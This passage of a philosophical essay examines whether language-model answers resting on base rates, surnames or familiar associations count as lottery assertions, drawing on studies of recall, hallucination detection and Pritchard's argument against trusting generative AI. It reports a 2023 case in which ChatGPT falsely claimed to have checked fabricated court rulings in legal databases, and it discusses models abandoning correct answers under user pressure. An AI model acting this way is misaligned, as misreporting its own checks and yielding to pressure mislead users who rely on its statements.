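So about 475 of these 525 entries are correct, and the probability that Ingrid was born in Toronto is roughly 90%. Before the search, the probability that she was born in Norway was 97%. A high-probability norm with a threshold of 95% would permit the claim based on her surname and forbid the one based on her own entry in the directory. The comparison between Joan and Peter had the same awkward result.

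We could check what the model's first answer depended on by asking it about an invented Brekkestad with a similar first name. If it answers "Norway" again, with the same confidence, then its first answer probably didn't depend on anything it had learned about Ingrid herself.

### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used invented people in this way. They gave language models unfinished sentences such as "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of". GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, continued with "Japan". No such person exists, so the model can't have memorised his citizenship. For Balo Windhair, also invented, it continued with "Canada", apparently because of the sentence's wording, not the name.

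Saynova and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can complete a sentence with a fact:

- In exact recall, it has memorised the fact and retrieves it.
- In heuristics recall, it relies on a surface cue, such as a Japanese-sounding name.
- In guesswork, it produces a suitable kind of answer, such as a city, but changes it when someone rewords the sentence.

They then examined 1,209 sentences from the CounterFact collection that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. To test whether the model relied on names, Saynova and colleagues had it complete "[name] is a common name in the following country" and checked whether its original answer was among the ten most likely continuations. To test whether it relied on wording, they replaced the person's name with "He" or "She" in the original sentence and looked for the same answer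 again.

These tests flagged 510 of the 1,209 completions as possible heuristics: 335 because of the wording, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. Only 478 looked like exact recall. The remaining 221 fitted neither description.

The tests show only that a shortcut was available, so the figure of 510 is not a count of lottery assertions. Astrid Lindgren has a Swedish name and was born in Sweden, so a model that had memorised her birthplace could still fail the name test. CounterFact also has only one wording for each fact, which made it impossible to pick out guesswork. The collection includes only correct completions, so we can't use it to measure how often the shortcuts lead to the right answer. "Canada" would be a poor guess about most people, so many of the 335 completions based on wording probably belong with the guessed birthday. The 175 that involve names are better candidates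 for the top right cell.

There is also evidence that these differences exist inside the models. Saynova and colleagues scrambled a model's internal representation of the subject's name, then restored one part of the network at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. The middle layers at the end of the name were especially important for exact recall, while no single position stood out for heuristics. In three models, a small classifier used these measurements to sort examples into four groups, the three kinds of completion and ordinary non-factual text, with 72% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

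We would expect this if some answers depend on stored facts about the subject and others don't. However, the researchers chose clear examples of each kind and left out the ambiguous ones, so ordinary answers could be much harder to sort.

### Training a model on surnames

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created a setup similar to the Brekkestad example. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictitious people, with attributes such as birth city, university and employer, and linked surnames to particular attributes. With probability ρ, a person had the attribute linked to their surname, and otherwise the program picked one at random. The researchers trained small models on half of the profiles and also taught the models to answer "I don't know" about people whose profiles they had not been trained on.

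As ρ rose, the models refused less often when asked about strangers. Larger models, up to a billion weights, did no better. Methods for detecting unsupported answers also worked less well, whether they used the model's confidence or its internal activity.

Many of these answers, which Wang and colleagues call hallucinations, must have been true. When ρ is 0.9, guessing from the surname gives the right answer for at least 90% of strangers from the same population. Such answers are lottery assertions, which the training was meant to replace with "I don't know". The experiment therefore suggests that refusal training works least well when guesses are most likely to be right. This is understandable, since a confident answer based on a surname looks much like one based on a profile.

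The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-5 and three other large models, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They couldn't control the training text this time, so they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often the names appeared together, the more confident the models were and the more often they gave the same answer across ten attempts. This is weaker evidence about lottery assertions, because two names can appear together for many reasons, including that the answer is correct and well documented.

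*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a misleading association. Barack Obama lived and worked in Chicago for many years, and his name often appears near the city's. A model might use that association to say that he was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu.

The association supports a claim about Obama's birthplace only to the extent that people tend to be born in the cities that writers mention alongside them. This is true even though the association is about Obama in particular, which seems to make the claim different from one based on a surname. Similarly, the rodeo organisers' photograph showed John himself in the crowd, but it bore on whether he had paid only because 700 of the 1,000 spectators hadn't. So a claim can start from evidence about one person and still depend on a frequency for its conclusion.

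To see how common such errors are, Cheang and colleagues asked the model LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual questions and got 3,506 correct answers. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Of the wrong answers, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

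Detectors that read the model's internal activity distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers well, scoring 0.91 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For associated errors they scored only 0.58 to 0.69. Training the model to refuse also worked better for unassociated errors. The model learned to refuse 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated errors when trained on that kind.

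Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is drawing on stored information, not whether its answer is true. If so, a detector might detect a guessed birthday but miss a lottery assertion. The study can't confirm this because its associated answers were all false, while lottery assertions are mostly true.

### Recognising a name

Perhaps a model could avoid lottery assertions by checking whether it has come across the person before. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found an internal signal for this in language models by using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components. Some components respond to whether the model recognises an athlete or a film, and strengthening them changed whether a chat model refused to answer.

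Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, looked for such a signal in twelve models, using the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. A simple classifier was given the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In the four models tested most fully, the classifier distinguished real names from invented ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.93. Some of this performance may come from spelling, since a classifier given only the letters scored 0.79.

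Of the four models, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer. When Brzezinka strengthened its familiarity signal, its refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes fell from 73% to zero, and it wrote fluent biographies of people who didn't exist. When he reversed the signal, its refusal rate for well-known athletes rose from 24% to 100%. The other three models gave 1,600 answers each without refusing, although their internal activity also separated real names from invented ones, so a model can have the signal without using it.

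Even a model that used the signal could still make lottery assertions, because it can recognise a name without having the particular fact that a user asks for. Qwen3-14B's internal activity distinguished real names from invented ones fairly well, but the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real people and places. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case study in which the mechanism for recognising a name also seemed separate from those that retrieve facts about it.

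Suppose that Ingrid Brekkestad once won a televised baking contest and a hundred articles describe her cakes. A model trained on them would recognise her name and might be more likely to answer questions about her. If none of the articles mentions her birthplace, the model's claim that she was born in Norway still rests on her surname.

### When a page names only a family of diseases

Retrieval can supply evidence about the particular case, as the directory did for Ingrid, but the retrieved page may be too general to answer the question. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied pages that name a broad family of diseases when the question is about a specific one. For example, when the question is which disease the drug lovastatin treats, the recorded answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but a page might mention only hyperlipidemia.

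The researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about drugs, each with five diseases to choose from and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The models answered each question first without a page to read and then with one. Some pages named the correct disease, some named only its family, and some discussed the drug without naming either. The wrong options were mostly diseases closely related to the correct one, so knowing the family wasn't enough to identify the answer.

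The main comparison covered three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and the 481 questions whose wrong options were all close relatives. The models declined to answer 28.5 percentage points more often when given pages that named neither the disease nor its family than when given no page. With pages that named only the family, the increase was 14.7 points, or 13.8 points less. A little over half of the extra answers given with the family-only pages were wrong. One of the three models, Qwen2.5 7B, showed almost no difference between the two kinds of page, so the average difference depends on the other two.

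Between 84% and 95% of the models' answers were correct when a page named the disease, compared with 45% to 59% when it named only the family.

These two groups of questions are about different drugs, and some facts may be harder than others. Rayeed and colleagues therefore took 130 pages that named the right disease and made two versions of each, one that replaced the disease's name with that of its family and one that deleted every sentence mentioning the disease. The models declined to answer 17.4 points less often with the family name than with the sentences deleted, and they answered wrongly 5.1 points more often. Since the questions were the same, the family name must have made the models more likely to answer.

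When the page names a family of diseases and a claim names a specific disease in it, the page supports only part of the claim. The page directly supports "Lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia", but it gives no reason to prefer one kind of hyperlipidemia to another. A reader with no other information could only choose the most common or most familiar kind.

Rayeed and colleagues tried almost exactly that with 410 facts. For each, they listed the diseases in the right family, usually about 14, and chose the one with the most research articles, whatever the drug was. This was correct 46.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for Qwen2.5 7B.

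These answers are right about half the time, so they belong in the bottom right cell of the table, and any sensible probability threshold would rule them out. They would become lottery assertions if one member of the family accounted for nearly all cases. For example, a page might state that a patient has diabetes, in a population where 98% of people with diabetes have type 2. A model that said "She has type 2 diabetes" without qualification would usually be right, but its claim would go beyond the page just as these answers do.

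Models with at least 7 billion weights gave their wrong answers based on a family name an average probability of 0.77 to 0.99, so their confidence gave little warning of error. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the recorded answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia, but the page had only "pneumonia". All five models in the wider study picked a type of bacterial pneumonia instead of declining to answer. A rule that lets a model assert any answer to which it assigns a high enough probability would permit many of these guesses, although the evidence on the page doesn't make them probable.

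The format may also have encouraged guessing. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without any options, no model gave the exact disease after reading a page that named only the family, and 17.5% to 45% of the answers named the family.

### Having the facts and not using them

A model may also answer from a familiar association even when it has all the evidence it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with 2,925 Scientist QA items, which are questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each item describes someone who could be either scientist and adds a fact that rules one of them out. One of their illustrations describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity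 might lead a model to say Einstein.

The researchers tested models from four companies at two levels of reasoning effort. Given only the two names, the models chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. When the question included a profile of each scientist, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time, and six of the eight settings produced no errors.

Each question came with two simpler ones that asked about the deciding facts separately. At the lower effort level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both correctly for 76% of the scientist pairs. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors. More reasoning reduced its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but GPT-5.2 improved only slightly and Gemini 3.1 Pro got a little worse.

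A model can have stored a fact without basing its answer on it. Philosophers make the same distinction for people. Suppose Joan has the winning number written in her diary but forgets to look, and tells her friend, based only on the odds, that her ticket lost. She had better evidence available, but her statement is still a lottery assertion. So if a model can state someone's birthplace when asked directly, that doesn't show that a related answer depended on it.

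The errors don't seem to come from a crude base rate, such as a tendency to pick whoever is more famous. Hu and colleagues measured fame from Wikipedia page views, article length and links, and found that every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models follow more specific associations, for example between a scientist and a prize or a university. But they observed only the models' answers, not the training text or the models' internal processes, so they can't show that frequencies caused any particular mistake.

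A second set of 500 questions is closer to everyday base rates. It is based on a puzzle in which someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. People usually walk such a short distance, so many models recommend walking, although you can't wash a car that you left at home. Error rates on these questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The puzzle contains everything needed to answer it, so a model that recommends walking seems to have given more weight to what people usually do than to what this person wants to do.

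### What researchers count as knowledge

If the knowledge norm applies to models, it matters what we count as a model's knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) report in *Defining Knowledge* that many researchers say a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". By that test, the model knows that Ingrid was born in Norway if she was, whatever its answer rests on, because the test only checks whether the answer is true.

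Fierro and colleagues consider this too lenient. They adapt five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. One definition counts true belief as knowledge, and they take a model to believe a claim if it has high confidence in the claim compared with the alternatives. They also require the model to believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that rules it out.

These conditions can rule out knowledge when a model's claims contradict each other. Llama-3-8B generated the claims that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. On this definition, it therefore didn't know that platypuses are mammals.

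But the conditions don't exclude lottery propositions. Suppose a model's confidence obeys the laws of probability, and it counts as believing any claim in which its confidence is above 0.95. If its confidence that Ingrid was born in Norway is 0.97, its confidence must be at least 0.97 in anything that follows from this, such as that she was born in Europe, and at most 0.03 in anything that rules it out. The model therefore believes everything that follows from the claim and nothing that rules it out. Any true claim above the threshold meets the conditions in the same way, including "This ticket lost". The extra conditions exclude only models whose confidence is inconsistent.

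Another definition requires justification as well as true belief. Fierro and colleagues mention a proposal that a well-calibrated model's probabilities could provide it. An answer based on the surname would then count as knowledge again, because a well-calibrated model should have exactly 97% confidence in that answer for someone called Brekkestad. It would not count under other kinds of justification, such as tracing the answer to a training document that states the fact.

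In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) aim to train models to answer more accurately, and first ask a model each question six times. If at least one answer matches the reference answer, they label the model as having knowledge. If all six answers have the same meaning, they also label it as honest. They measure agreement in meaning with semantic entropy, which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as their meanings vary more.

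If the model answers "Norway" six times and Ingrid was born there, it gets both the honesty label and the knowledge label. If it gives the same answer about her cousin, who was born in Canada, it gets only the honesty label. Nothing about the model differs between the two cases, because it relied on the same surname with the same confidence. Some philosophers would accept that result, since equal grounds don't guarantee equal knowledge. But they would have to defend it against Hawthorne's parity reasoning, and the labeling scheme includes no such defense.

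The requirement of one match in six is also easy to meet by luck. A model that picked at random among five possible answers, independently each time, would miss the right one all six times with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so it would get the label for knowledge about 74% of the time. It would rarely get the label for honesty as well, because its answers would vary. A model that bases its answer on a surname gives the same answer every time, so checking for consistency doesn't detect it.

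The labels can still be useful for training, where the aim is to get more answers right, but using them to decide whether a model satisfies the knowledge norm is a problem.

Fierro and colleagues surveyed about a hundred people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, about definitions of knowledge. The most popular definition depends on how the belief came about. It says that knowledge must come from intellectual virtue, which for a model they take to mean that only truthfulness led it to the belief. Among philosophers, 62% agreed with it, as did 57% of computer scientists. The two groups differed more over defining knowledge as true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected.

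It is hard to say what intellectual virtue would be in a language model. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers might look inside the model to tell whether it is recalling a fact or guessing. For lottery assertions, researchers would also have to distinguish recall from reliable shortcuts, since a model that relies on surnames isn't guessing at random and is usually right.

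## Whether a known error rate makes every model claim a lottery claim

Suppose a user knows that a chatbot gets 3% of its answers wrong, but can't tell which ones. Each answer then looks a bit like a lottery ticket, because any given answer is probably right but some user will get a wrong one. If this comparison is right, a chatbot that answers "Canberra" is in Joan's position, no matter how many atlases its training text contained.

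Pritchard makes a similar argument in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, which came out in *Synthese* in August 2026. Nobody seems to have published a reply yet.

### Pritchard's argument

Pritchard accepts that generative AI is usually accurate. He thinks that we still shouldn't trust it, for these reasons:

1. We can appropriately rely on a source only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily be wrong.
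2. Knowledge requires safety too.
3. A source can be reliable, in the sense that it is very probably right, without being safe.
4. Hallucinations show that generative AI is reliable but unsafe.
5. So someone whose only ground for a belief is that generative AI produced it doesn't have knowledge.

He illustrates the third step with a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails whenever someone pulls the cord, and with a car that barely starts each morning. A belief that your lottery ticket lost, based on the odds, has the same weakness. Reading the result in a respected newspaper is different, he thinks, because newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

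Pritchard also distinguishes trusting an object from trusting a person. To deserve trust as a person, an informant must at least believe what they tell you. In his view, generative AI can't believe its own output because it doesn't understand it. He concludes that trusting it as a person is as mistaken as feeling betrayed by a thermometer. The five steps are meant to rule out trusting it as an object, the way we trust a thermometer.

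The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for its output, for example from checking it. He also leaves open the possibility that a future kind of AI could be safe, though he doubts that AI agents will be, since they use the same technology.

Pritchard's argument is about what a user can know, while whether a claim is a lottery assertion depends on what supports it. Suppose Peter has read the winning number in the paper, but most people on his street invent lottery results. A stranger stops someone at random, who happens to be Peter, and believes him when he says that a ticket lost. The stranger probably doesn't know that the ticket lost, because he could so easily have stopped a liar. But Peter's statement isn't a lottery assertion, because he read the number.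 Similarly, Pritchard could be right about chatbot users even if few of the answers they receive are lottery assertions.

### Does trust require safety?

Anyone would refuse a parachute that fails on one jump in a hundred, whatever the reason for the failures, so the example doesn't show that we care about safety in addition to probability. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a reserve because it makes a fatal failure hard to bring about, not because the main parachute is unreliable. But a reserve also makes a fatal failure less likely. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently of the other, both fail once in 10,000.

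How probable a failure is can differ from how easily it could occur. Suppose one parachute contains a random device that jams it if a particular number comes up out of a billion. Another has no such device but fails once in 10,000 jumps, when several unusual faults occur together. The first parachute is the unsafe one, since a slightly different draw would jam it, but most people would still rather jump with it. Pritchard holds that risk depends on how easily a bad outcome could occur, so he may have to say that they are choosing the riskier parachute, which is hard to believe.

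This is a problem for the claim about reliance, but not necessarily for the claim about knowledge. Many people who would bet on Joan being right still deny that she knows. Annie's ticket in the Intergalactic Lottery doesn't refute the claim about knowledge either. Her belief seems safe without being knowledge, which shows at most that safety isn't enough for knowledge.

Pritchard offers another case against the view that the odds give knowledge. Suppose someone you know tears up your ticket because they concluded from the odds alone that it had lost. Pritchard says you would be appalled and would protest that they didn't know. You probably would, but the ticket was still worth something at that point, as Mary's was, and it was yours. Those are good reasons to be appalled even if they had known.

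### When the error rate is known

DeRose thinks the readers in his newspaper lottery can say flatly that the Bulls won, even though they know about the bad copy. If he is right, knowing that a source has an error rate doesn't make everything it reports a lottery proposition.

What the readers can't flatly say is that their own copy is a good one. For this they have only the odds. A chatbot's user can make the same two kinds of claim:

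- "Canberra is the capital of Australia." The support for this includes everything that led the model to answer "Canberra" and not "Sydney".
- "This answer isn't one of the 3% that are wrong." If the user has only the error rate to go on, this is a lottery proposition.

If a model answers "Canberra" and Canberra is the capital, then its answer isn't one of its errors. This makes it easy to move from the claim that Canberra is the capital to the claim that the answer isn't an error, which leaves the user with the same discomfort as the newspaper's readers. But only the second claim rests on the error rate.

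DeRose's newspaper example shows that a known error rate needn't prevent flat assertion, but not that every error rate allows it. His newspaper misleads one reader in a million, while this chatbot misleads 30,000 in a million. If three copies in every hundred had the scores reversed, plenty of readers would start to say "according to my paper". We also don't need safety or lotteries to explain the problem with repeating claims from a source that is wrong this often, because a high-probability norm with a threshold of 0.99 already forbids it.

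In DeRose's conversation about misprints, a calm reminder that newspapers can be wrong doesn't stop anyone from saying who won. He adds that a determined sceptic can get people to retreat to "Well, probably", even about an ordinary newspaper. Chatbots often carry a warning that they make mistakes, which may affect people more like the calm reminder than like the sceptic.

### Hallucinations and retractions

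The argument depends mostly on step 4. Every source makes mistakes, so Pritchard has to show that generative AI could easily have been wrong even when it was right.

Pritchard starts from the observation that an AI usually retracts a hallucination at once when a user points it out. A confused person would have believed the claim, and a liar would probably have defended it. Pritchard infers that the AI was indifferent to the truth rather than mistaken or lying, and he borrows Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference" to describe this. Training on human text makes accurate answers the default, but an indifferent source will also produce false ones easily.

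The premise about retraction isn't always true. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus describes a 2023 case in which two lawyers submitted a document citing court rulings that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it had no way to search. This is one old case involving a much weaker system than today's, but it is the kind of doubling down that Pritchard says we don't see.

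Even where models do retract false answers, we need to know whether they also retract true ones when challenged. Suppose a researcher challenges 100 false answers and 100 true ones in the same words. If the model withdraws 90 of the false answers and 10 of the true ones, its retractions depend considerably on the truth, which is the opposite of indifference. If it withdraws 90 of each, it is giving way to the user, perhaps because people who graded its answers in training preferred agreement to argument. We can then learn from its retractions how it responds to pressure, but very little about how it arrived at the original answers. Pritchard reports no comparison of this kind. People also back down under pressure about things they know, as DeRose's newspaper readers do.

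A more basic problem is that indifference doesn't make a source unsafe. A thermometer has no interest in the temperature, yet we learn the temperature from it. Pritchard's own paper gives another example, taken from Jennifer Lackey, of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it, although she doesn't believe it. Pritchard thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but he also says that they can and should rely on what she tells them. So a source can deserve reliance without believing its claims, provided that something else keeps it accurate.

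Pritchard has better evidence in the way image models fail. Two pictures can look identical to a person, yet a model describes one correctly and gets the other completely wrong because a few pixels differ. The model is easily wrong here in the sense that a tiny change in the input ruins the output. However, researchers usually find such pictures by searching for them, so it isn't clear how easily a user would run into one. The equivalent for text is an answer that changes when someone rewords the question, which is how Saynova and colleagues identify guesswork. Some answers change in this way, but others stay the same however the question is worded.

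Magnus expects fragility throughout because he thinks a chatbot has a map of what people say and no separate model of the world they are talking about. When it claims to quote a source, only the weights distinguish the quotation from any other text that would fit, and something else in the conversation can always change which text it produces. He suggests that a model trained on everything people say about chess might play decently and then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. He considers a counterexample, a small model trained only on records of the board game Othello, which had an internal representation of the board. He thinks this result doesn't extend to a chatbot, because its training text also discusses the history of the game and the Shakespeare play.

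But Magnus is describing differences of degree, which can be very large. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a far higher probability than "Sydney" in every ordinary conversation about capitals. Some strange conversation could reverse them, but that doesn't mean a reversal could easily happen. A model whose answers about court rulings change easily may still answer consistently about capitals.

### Which source is it?

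Whether "the source" could easily be wrong depends on what we count as the source. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that evaluates a belief by the method that produced it. Magnus argues that a single error rate for chatbots wouldn't make sense. The rate differs between chatbots, versions of the same chatbot, topics and ways of asking.

Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions, of which 800 are about well-attested facts, such as capitals, and 200 are about obscure people and events. If the model gets 0.1% of the first group and 30% of the second wrong, we would expect about 61 errors, nearly all of them about obscure matters. The source of the answer "Canberra" then has an error rate of about 6% if we define it as the model in general, but 0.1% if we define it as the model on well-attested facts.

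Retrieval adds a third candidate. A model that has the text of a ruling in its input can still misreport it, but it is much less likely to invent one. Magnus himself says that anyone who wants to cite real publications should query library records, and a chatbot connected to a legal database can do that. The lawyers in 2023 used a system that had no database to search.

DeRose noticed the same ambiguity in "my paper is accurate", where "my paper" can mean the copy in his hands or the newspaper that thousands of people read. He doesn't seem to know that the sentence is true if he is thinking about the one bad copy, but he seems to know it perfectly well if he is thinking about the *Houston Chronicle*, which he has read for years and would have dropped if it often got scores wrong.

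A narrower description of the source isn't always better. If the source is "the model answering this exact question today with these settings", it is either always right or always wrong, so every true answer comes from a perfect source and the problem disappears trivially. A sensible description groups cases by whatever makes errors more or less likely, such as how often the training text reported a fact or whether the model has been given a relevant document. Users benefit only if they can also tell roughly which group a question belongs to. Most people can tell that Australia's capital is better documented than the birthplace of a vet called Ingrid Brekkestad, but it is harder to judge this for something like the dose of a moderately common drug.

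Pritchard's argument works best for the model as a whole, because his evidence, that hallucinations occur and are hard to predict, is about its output overall. That evidence doesn't show that the model is unsafe on capital cities, just as a newspaper's inaccurate horoscopes don't show that its football scores are unsafe.

### How often current models are wrong

Published error rates differ so much that they support Magnus's doubt about a single figure. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives three main results for each model on a benchmark of factual recall that covers business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers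 divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

The hallucination rate is not the proportion of a model's answers that are false. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other five wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

For two leading models, the October 2026 figures are enough to work out roughly what happened on every 100 questions:

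| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share of its right and wrong answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5 | 4.5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the page, but it seldom declined to answer. Carbon got fewer questions right and far fewer wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, while Fable's works out to about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest rate, at 4%.

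The newest OpenAI models answer more freely than Google's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so a model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate.

These questions are hard by design. For the current version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer distinguished between models because they had become too easy, so we can infer little from the figures about accuracy on well-attested facts. Models have still improved quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong, whereas Carbon is now right about 13 times as often as it is wrong.

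OpenAI reported a much lower rate for an earlier model. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. The 2% and the 59% are for different versions and, it seems, very different measures, so the gap doesn't mean the model became thirty times worse. But a user who has heard that "Astra hallucinates 2% of the time" and another who has heard 59% could both be quoting real figures.

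A new version of a model can also be more or less willing to guess. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 did better overall on the benchmark than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. Someone who had learned how far to trust Opus 4.8's answers would have had to relearn this for Opus 5.

None of these rates measures how many claims are lottery assertions, since a correct guess based on a surname gets the same mark as a remembered fact.

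### The parked car

People's claims are open to the same suspicion. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised the problem in 1990 with the example of a parked car. A man left his car on a city street a few hours ago, and when someone asks where it is, he names the street without hesitation. But thieves take some cars from that part of town every day, and he has no special evidence that they left his alone. Vogel compares parking there to entering a lottery in which the thieves pick the cars.

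Suppose thieves take one car in 10,000 during an afternoon. The man is then a hundred times more likely to be wrong about his car than Joan was about the ticket. If a thief could easily have chosen his car instead of the one behind it, his belief isn't safe, and by step 2 he doesn't know where his car is. Similar reasoning threatens our claims about where our friends live, whether the corner shop is still open, and most of what we haven't checked in the last few minutes.

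Pritchard could say that the theft isn't a close enough possibility to matter. That may be right, but he would then need to explain why a hallucination about Canberra is a close possibility when the theft isn't. He can't just say that hallucinations are more common, because safety was supposed to differ from probability, and for well-attested facts hallucinations may not be more common. If he accepts that the man doesn't know, his standard also rules out many human claims, and unreliability no longer distinguishes chatbots from people.

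Some claims by models resemble the claim about the parked car more closely than "Canberra" does. Suppose a model's training ended in the spring, when several news reports named Maria Ortiz as the director of a small museum. In the autumn a user asks who runs the museum, and the model answers, "Maria Ortiz." The reports are evidence about this particular museum, but the model has no evidence about the summer and must rely on how often museum directors leave. If Ortiz had resigned in July, the model would have given the same answer, just as the man would have named the same street if his car had been gone.

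We don't usually accuse the man of a lottery assertion, so it would be odd to accuse the model of one. Both can check their claims, the man by walking round the corner and the model by searching the museum's website. Without a search, the model can say that Ortiz was the director in the spring, a claim that doesn't depend on how often directors leave.

### Sampling as a lottery

Pritchard doesn't discuss how a chatbot chooses its words, but that process may be the best evidence that its answers could easily have been different. Many systems choose words by a random draw, as in a lottery. Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 0.98, and every other token would begin a wrong answer. The system picks a random number between 0 and 1 and prints the right token if the number is below 0.98, so about one run in fifty goes wrong. If an answer contains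 ten facts and each depends on a separate draw of this kind, all ten are right about 82% of the time.

A user who gets the right answer has depended on luck, as a lottery ticket's owner does. With a slightly different random number, the same question would have produced a false answer. Raising the probability of a correct answer to 0.999999 gives the model the same chance of error as Joan had, but the answer still depends on a random draw. If Joan could easily have been wrong because the balls might have fallen differently, the same seems to be true of anyone who relies on a sampled answer.

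But the draw in Joan's lottery determines whether her claim is true, since she says "Your ticket lost" whatever the result, whereas sampling determines which claim the model makes about a capital that is Canberra in any case. Sampling is much closer to the newspaper lottery, where chance decides which copy you pick up and the Bulls have won regardless. On an unlucky run, the user would have believed that the capital is Sydney. Whether the belief about Canberra is safe therefore depends, as it did for the newspaper, on whether we consider only that belief or every belief the user might have formed by asking. Pritchard's question about whether a source could easily be in error suggests that he would consider them all.

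Developers can also remove the random draw, which they can't do with a real lottery. A common setting keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen probability, such as 0.95. A token with a probability of 0.98 is then the only one left, so the model always picks it. Users can also reduce errors by asking five times and taking the most common answer. At least three of the five runs must be wrong to mislead them, which happens about once in 13,000 times if the runs are independent and each has a 2% chance of error.

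The simplest way to pick a token is always to choose the most likely one. Suppose a model uses this method on 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. On every question it gives one answer a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.02, and it is perfectly calibrated, so the more probable answer is right 980 times.

- If the system draws in proportion to the probabilities, it picks the wrong answer on about 20 of the 980 questions where the model favours the right one. On the other 20 it usually picks the favoured answer, which is wrong. That makes about 39 errors.
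- If the system always takes the favoured answer, it is wrong on the 20 questions where the model favours the wrong one, and on no others.

This method removes the errors that came from the draw, about half of the total. The remaining 20 come from what the model learned. Asking the same question again won't reveal them, because the model will repeat the mistake, except when small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculation change an answer. Rewording the question might expose some of these errors.

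Always choosing the likeliest token also doesn't change the kind of support a claim has. If a model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.97 because of Ingrid's surname, this method guarantees that it says "Norway", but the claim is still a lottery assertion. If another model gives "Norway" the same probability because its training data included a report about her, sampling makes it give a different answer about three times in a hundred, but when it says "Norway", its claim rests on that report. Random sampling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a lottery assertion.

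### What checking adds

Pritchard's allowance for independent support applies to much ordinary chatbot use, because people often ask about subjects they partly know and notice when an answer is absurd. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, shows how much this filtering could achieve. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and a user can tell true answers from false ones 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the user will accept 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so about 93% of the accepted answers will be true.

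Iizuka doesn't claim that real users filter this well. Chatbots may not show the signs we use to tell when a person is bluffing, and people who treat a chatbot as human may look for the wrong signs.

A 93% probability of being true doesn't make a claim safe either, so it matters how the user filters claims. If the lawyer in 2023 had looked up the rulings in a legal database, he would have found that they weren't there. His belief in any ruling would then have depended on whether it was real. Asking the chatbot again gave him no independent evidence, and judging whether the rulings sounded plausible would hardly have helped, since they sounded like real ones.

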